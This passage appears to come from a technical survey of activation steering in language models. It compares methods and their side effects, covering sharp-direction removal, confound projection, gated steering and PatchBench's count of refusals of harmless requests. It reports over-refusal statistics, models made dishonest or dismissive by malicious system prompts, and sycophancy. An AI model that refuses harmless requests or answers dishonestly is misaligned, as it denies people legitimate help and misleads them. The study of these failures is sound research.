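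One possible reason mathematics suffered while MMLU stayed within 3 points is that a written solution gives steering hundreds of tokens to act on, while a multiple-choice answer may give it only one. In an extreme case, Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried when they steered only the last token position, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all positions. They switched to GSM8K with written solutions as their main capability test.

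The intended effects also carried over unevenly. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in nine. Among the nine cases with a clear effect in the original domain, the median effect in the new domain was 46.5% as large.

In all of these behavioural tests, the model chose between two answers. To test free-form answers, Raj gave each model 24 prompts per behaviour, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for that behaviour.

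| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Some replies from Llama 3.1 never ended, including 7 of 24 when Raj steered it to refuse less. The scores exclude these prompts, so they understate the damage. A team whose users read free-form answers should include such answers in the selection data as well as in the final test.

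### Feature steering at a single strength

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses than Raj's budgets allow. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning under each of 14 requests, and a judge model rated the replies for behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

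| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

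The damage depended heavily on the request. On the smaller model, Auto Steer left accuracy at 60.8% for conciseness but only 32.2% for humour.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Their data support a narrower conclusion because, as they acknowledge, they tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. The prompt preserved accuracy but hardly changed the behaviour, especially on the 70B model. A weaker setting of Auto Steer might have matched this small effect with little damage. If damage grows with the square of the effect, the accuracy loss on the 8B model would have been about 2 points instead of 18, though this rule may not hold at such high strengths. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is better evidence for prompting because it tested most methods at many strengths.

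To compare compressed and full-precision versions of a model more fairly, Bhandari and Wade first find the strength at which each version reaches the same effect, such as half the largest effect observed, and then compare capability at those strengths. For sentiment steering, the drop in GSM8K accuracy with 8-bit weights differed from the drop at full precision by about 1 point, which is within the noise. However, compressing Mistral's weights to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. A team that plans to serve a compressed model should run the whole selection on that model and measure the steering budget from its unsteered score.

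## When changing the strength is not enough

Sometimes a sweep finds no strength that achieves enough of the target effect while keeping side effects within budget. Trying more values of α won't help, because α only moves the intervention along its trade-off frontier. The team has to change the vector, the inputs that receive it, or the method.

A team can detect this problem before a full sweep by measuring at one small strength, because damage grows roughly with the square of the gain. Suppose a small α reduces sycophantic answers by 5 points at a KL divergence of 0.01, and the team wants 20 points within a limit of 0.05. Four times the gain would bring about 16 times the damage, a KL divergence of 0.16. Within the limit, the team could gain only about 11 points. To reach 20, it needs a vector that does less than a third of the damage at equal gain. This estimate is too pessimistic for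 behaviours that appear suddenly above some threshold, so it's worth trying a few larger strengths and other layers before giving up on the vector.

Measuring side effects separately on prompts that do and don't trigger the unwanted behaviour helps to find their cause. Side effects on both sets suggest a problem with the vector. Side effects mainly on prompts that don't trigger the behaviour suggest that steering is being applied too widely. If the output becomes incoherent before the target behaviour changes much, steering may be the wrong tool.

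### Sharp directions

A small component of a steering vector can cause much of its damage. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues look for such components in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026) by measuring how a loss curves as the steering vector changes. The loss is the negative log-probability that the answer starts with a token that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Its second derivatives with respect to the vector form a matrix that gives the curvature in every direction. Small changes to the vector along the directions with the most curvature, which they call *sharp*, have large effects that vary from prompt to prompt.

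An iterative method finds the leading eigenvectors from 12 prompts in about 40 seconds per layer. With the 15 sharpest as the columns of a matrix $E$, the cleaned vector is

$$v_{\text{clean}}=v-EE^\top v$$

The main term in the curvature matrix is typically a Fisher information matrix, which MISVO uses to measure damage. Removing the sharp directions is therefore equivalent to an infinite penalty on the 15 directions that affect the output most and no penalty on the rest.

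The experiments used difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sharp directions held 1–5% of each vector's squared norm, compared with about 0.4% expected for 15 random directions. Removing the sharp directions shortened the vectors by less than 3% and cut worst-case curvature by a median factor of four. This factor is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth, so it does not measure the change in curvature along the vectors themselves.

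Steering along the sharp component alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Random directions had rates of 60–86% in most conditions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's score compares the target token with an opposing token without using the unsteered model as a baseline, so even a vector with no effect could have a high rate.

Full answers provide better evidence. The cleaned vector beat the plain one in all 25 conditions tested, most clearly on refusal of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the plain vector was meant to increase refusal but lowered it from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. At one layer, reversing the sign of the plain vector gave only 68% refusal, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. Gains on sycophancy were much smaller, from 0.01 to 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale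 in the largest test.

However, these tests used only one strength per behaviour, and it was probably too high. On Llama-3.1-8B at α = 3, the plain vector caused a KL divergence of about 19 per token. The divergence with the cleaned vector was three to four times lower, but still far above the limit of 0.1 in SteeringSafety's filter. A weaker plain vector might have worked too. In a separate comparison, Azizi and colleagues report 92% refusal on Qwen with the plain vector and 100% with the cleaned one. A team should therefore compare the two vectors at equal effect, not at equal α.

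The number of directions to remove also needs tuning. Removing just one direction raised refusal on Qwen from 44% to 90%. For sycophancy on Llama, removing five directions worked better than removing 25.

In the one setting tested, the sharp directions overlapped with the directions of highest activation variance no more than random directions would. This is a reason to doubt damage matrices built from activations, such as COAST's.

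### Confounds in the examples

Other harmful components come from the examples. If most of the sycophantic examples are about politics, the difference of means will include a push towards politics, and collecting more examples of the same kind won't remove it. Xenos and colleagues identify such confounds by comparing the target with other concepts.

They first average the activations for each concept, then take the mean of these averages as a common centre. Let $S_t$ be the second moment of the target's activations around this centre, and $\bar S$ the average second moment for the other concepts. The directions to keep are the leading eigenvectors of

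$$S_t-r\bar S$$

where $r$ sets how strongly to suppress variation that other concepts share. The steering vector is the target's average minus the common centre, projected onto these directions.

Suppose the target's activations have a mean square of 4 along the concept's direction and 9 along a topic's direction, while other concepts' activations have mean squares of 1 and 9 along the same two directions. At $r=1$, the concept's direction scores 3 and the topic's scores 0, so the method ranks the concept's direction higher. At $r=0.2$, the scores are 3.8 and 7.2, so the topic's direction ranks higher.

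Xenos and colleagues tested the method by adding a topic confound to the training data. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic group. Without projection, the steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set, on a scale from 0 to 2. With projection, the skewed set gave a score of 0.543, which was 88% of the method's score with the natural mix. Directly removing the known topic direction gave 0.583.

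As expected, projection reduced the cosine between the steering vector and the planted topic's direction from 0.849 to 0.071. To test quickly for a suspected topic, a team can subtract the average activation on other texts from the average on texts about that topic, then compute the cosine between the result and its steering vector.

The method needs labelled examples of other concepts, though five to ten concepts gave most of the benefit. It can't remove a confound that appears only in the target's examples, because nothing then distinguishes the confound from the concept. Fixing this requires writing more varied examples.

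### Steering only where it is needed

A vector against toxic language has no useful effect on an arithmetic problem, but plain steering adds it there anyway. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduce DSAS, which multiplies the push by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1. For a plain steering vector,

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,g(h)\,v,\qquad g(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+b)}}$$

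(The original notation for α is λ.) The gate is a classifier with weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$, trained separately at each layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 control sentences that should stay as they are. Each token gets its own gate value, so the steering can be strong on one token and nearly absent on the next.

The next table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3% of its original value.

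| Model | Unsteered | Difference of means | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

DSAS also beat AlphaSteer on all three models. The strengths were chosen using the same tests that produced these results, so all the figures slightly overstate performance.

The gate adds one parameter per dimension plus a constant, or 4,097 per layer in a model with 4,096 dimensions. AlphaSteer's matrix has about 17 million parameters, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. But even 4,097 parameters are a lot to fit to 64 sentences. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training data perfectly even if the labels are random, so high training accuracy is weak evidence that it will work on new sentences.

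To reduce the risk of overfitting, DSAS first compresses the activations to five principal components, which leaves six parameters to fit. In cross-validation, the gate did about as well without compression, so overfitting was not a serious problem on this dataset. On 600 new comments from the same source, the gate's accuracy was 76–80%, depending on the model.

When noise was added to the training activations, the gate learned nothing and its output approached 0.5 everywhere. This does little harm, because it is the same as plain steering at half the strength. It is more dangerous for the gate to learn the wrong feature. If all the toxic training examples were about football, for instance, the gate might apply steering to ordinary match reports.

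### Projection-aware steering

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use the steering direction itself to decide which tokens to steer. They train a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, and its weights give a steering direction $\hat v$ of length one. Each token's projection is $\rho=\hat v\cdot h$, and the classifier's boundary is at $\rho=m$. Tokens at or above the boundary stay unchanged. Two methods treat those below it differently:

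- **Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP)** moves every such token to the same projection $s=\mu+\alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for honest answers.
- **Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP)** adds $2\alpha(m-\rho)\hat v$, so at α = 1 it reflects the token across the boundary.

StMP moves borderline tokens much less than StTP does. With $m=0$ and $s=3$, a token at −0.1 moves by 3.1 under StTP but only 0.2 under StMP at α = 1. A token at −2 moves by 5 under StTP and by 4 under StMP.

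The main tests gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. With a benign prompt and no steering, the scores were 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
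| No steering | 24 | 82% | 25 | 82% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 69% | 78 | 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 66% | 75 | 78% |
| StMP | 62 | 79% | 71 | 82% |

StMP preserved MMLU scores best but restored the least honesty and compassion, so its advantage may come partly from a weaker effect. Honesty steering with StTP lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than uniform steering did. Herbster and colleagues found that many neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, fell below the honesty boundary, and StTP pushed them all the way to the target. On Qwen3.6-27B, both methods kept the MMLU score within about 2.5 points of the original.

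A test on toxicity, which played no part in developing the methods, makes a stronger case for them. On Llama, uniform steering raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, StTP to 83 and StMP to 79. At the strength that gave this result, answers from the uniformly steered model won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model on general instructions, where 50% would mean no loss. StTP and StMP stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. (The two measurements used nearby but different layers.)

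Running the gate on ordinary text and counting how many tokens it steers is an easy way to check for the Llama failure in advance. A classifier trained only on honest and dishonest answers has no examples of neutral text to learn from. DSAS avoids this gap by also training on examples that should stay unchanged.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

MMLU is a lenient test for gated steering because exam questions look nothing like the inputs that should open the gate. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests harder cases. It starts with 50 harmful requests that each model had answered and adds variations on each request, ten of them harmless. Five of the harmless variations keep the structure of the original request, and the other five reuse its harmful words in an innocent context.

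PatchBench measures collateral damage with the *Benign Neighbour Preservation Score*, the percentage of harmless variations that the model does not refuse. A second score gives the percentage of harmful requests that it refuses, including paraphrases and translations. PatchBench does not cover DSAS, StTP or StMP, but it compares three other adaptive methods, AlphaSteer, CAST and AdaSteer, with a uniform refusal vector. CAST steers only when a prompt's activations match a learned condition, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength according to how harmful the prompt appears.

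| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused / benign preserved / MMLU (%) | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused / benign preserved / MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31 / 97 / 68 | 18 / 99 / 58 |
| Uniform vector | 88 / 48 / 62 | 87 / 28 / 41 |
| CAST | 82 / 71 / 68 | 59 / 77 / 58 |
| AdaSteer | 89 / 65 / 62 | 88 / 87 / 54 |
| AlphaSteer | 88 / 74 / 66 | 66 / 95 / 48 |

Neither MMLU nor benign preservation can replace the other as a test. CAST on Llama lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points but benign preservation by 26.3, while AlphaSteer on Gemma lowered MMLU by 10 points but benign preservation by only 4.

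All three adaptive methods preserved more benign requests than the uniform vector on both models, so gating helped, though imperfectly. On Llama, AlphaSteer's mistakes were mostly refusals of benign prompts structured like harmful requests, while AdaSteer often refused benign prompts that merely contained harmful words. These mistakes show what kind of example to add to each gate's control set. The preservation score counts only refusals, so a benign request counts as preserved even if the answer is useless.

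### Behaviours that respond poorly to steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (November 2025), Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 with difference-of-means vectors and strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Prompting, same model | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
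| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a doctor | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering matched prompting on traits but did much worse on identities. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's style but can't supply the facts that a role requires. This is plausible, but they tried only one layer, and another might work better for identities. On formatting, steering worked well for double spacing but was often worse than prompting for capital letters.

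Steering had severe side effects. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 in the two models tested with prompting. Mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages include strengths well past the useful range, so the damage is smaller at a well-chosen α. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, so changing α cannot help if the peak is too low. Relevance and coherence fell steadily as strength increased.

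The separation between positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviours would respond to steering (correlation −0.05), so a team needs to run a short pilot to find out. A pilot at one layer can miss a setting that works, but a wider search may not find one either. Bas and Novak point out that Tan and colleagues found behaviours that could not be steered at any layer or strength.

Xenos and colleagues found a similar divide with better vectors. Their method beat prompting on emotions and personality traits in all three models they tested. On the AxBench concepts, which are mostly topics to mention, a short prompt scored 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, while their method scored 0.78.

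Prompts have weaknesses too. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, but only from 93% to 80% with the vectors of Xenos and colleagues. A prompt is also a weak defence when someone else controls part of the input, as in the tests with malicious system prompts.

Fine-tuning is worth considering when a behaviour must persist without a prompt and steering can't produce it within the budget. There is less direct evidence for this choice. Herbster and colleagues cite a study by Rowan Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning improved honesty more than steering did. But steering reduced dishonest answers on the MASK honesty benchmark by only 15% in that study, compared with about 60% in Herbster and colleagues' own work, which they credit to better examples and a better choice of layer.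 A poor steering result may therefore be due to a poor vector. A fine-tuned model also needs the same side-effect tests as a steered one.

### Diagnosing the problem

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quick test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from two halves of the examples differ | Sampling noise | Cosine between the two vectors | Add example pairs |
| Losses even on prompts that need steering | Sharp directions in the vector | Remove 1, 5 and 15 sharp directions and compare damage at equal effect | Use the cleaned vector if it does less damage |
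| Answers drift towards one topic or style | Confound in the examples | Cosine between the vector and the suspected topic | Balance the examples or use a contrastive projection |
| The behaviour moves the wrong way | Unsuitable layer or sharp directions | Small positive and negative α at several layers | Change layer or clean the vector before trying a reversed sign |
| Losses mainly on prompts that never needed steering | Vector applied too widely | Score the two groups of prompts separately | Add a gate |
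| A gated model loses general ability | Gate opens on neutral text | Share of ordinary tokens that it steers | Add neutral text to the gate's training data, or try StMP |
| A gated model passes MMLU but refuses harmless requests | Gate responds to wording or structure | Harmless variations of harmful requests | Add such prompts to the control set |
| Style changes, but facts or format are wrong | The behaviour needs knowledge or precise rules | Write a short prompt and compare | Use the prompt, with any facts the role requires |
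| The prompt works at first but fades in long conversations | Prompt drift | Score the behaviour at turns 1, 10 and 20 | Combine the prompt with gentle steering |
| Neither a prompt nor a clean vector works at any layer tried | The model may lack the behaviour | Test a small fine-tuned version | Fine-tune, then repeat all the side-effect tests |
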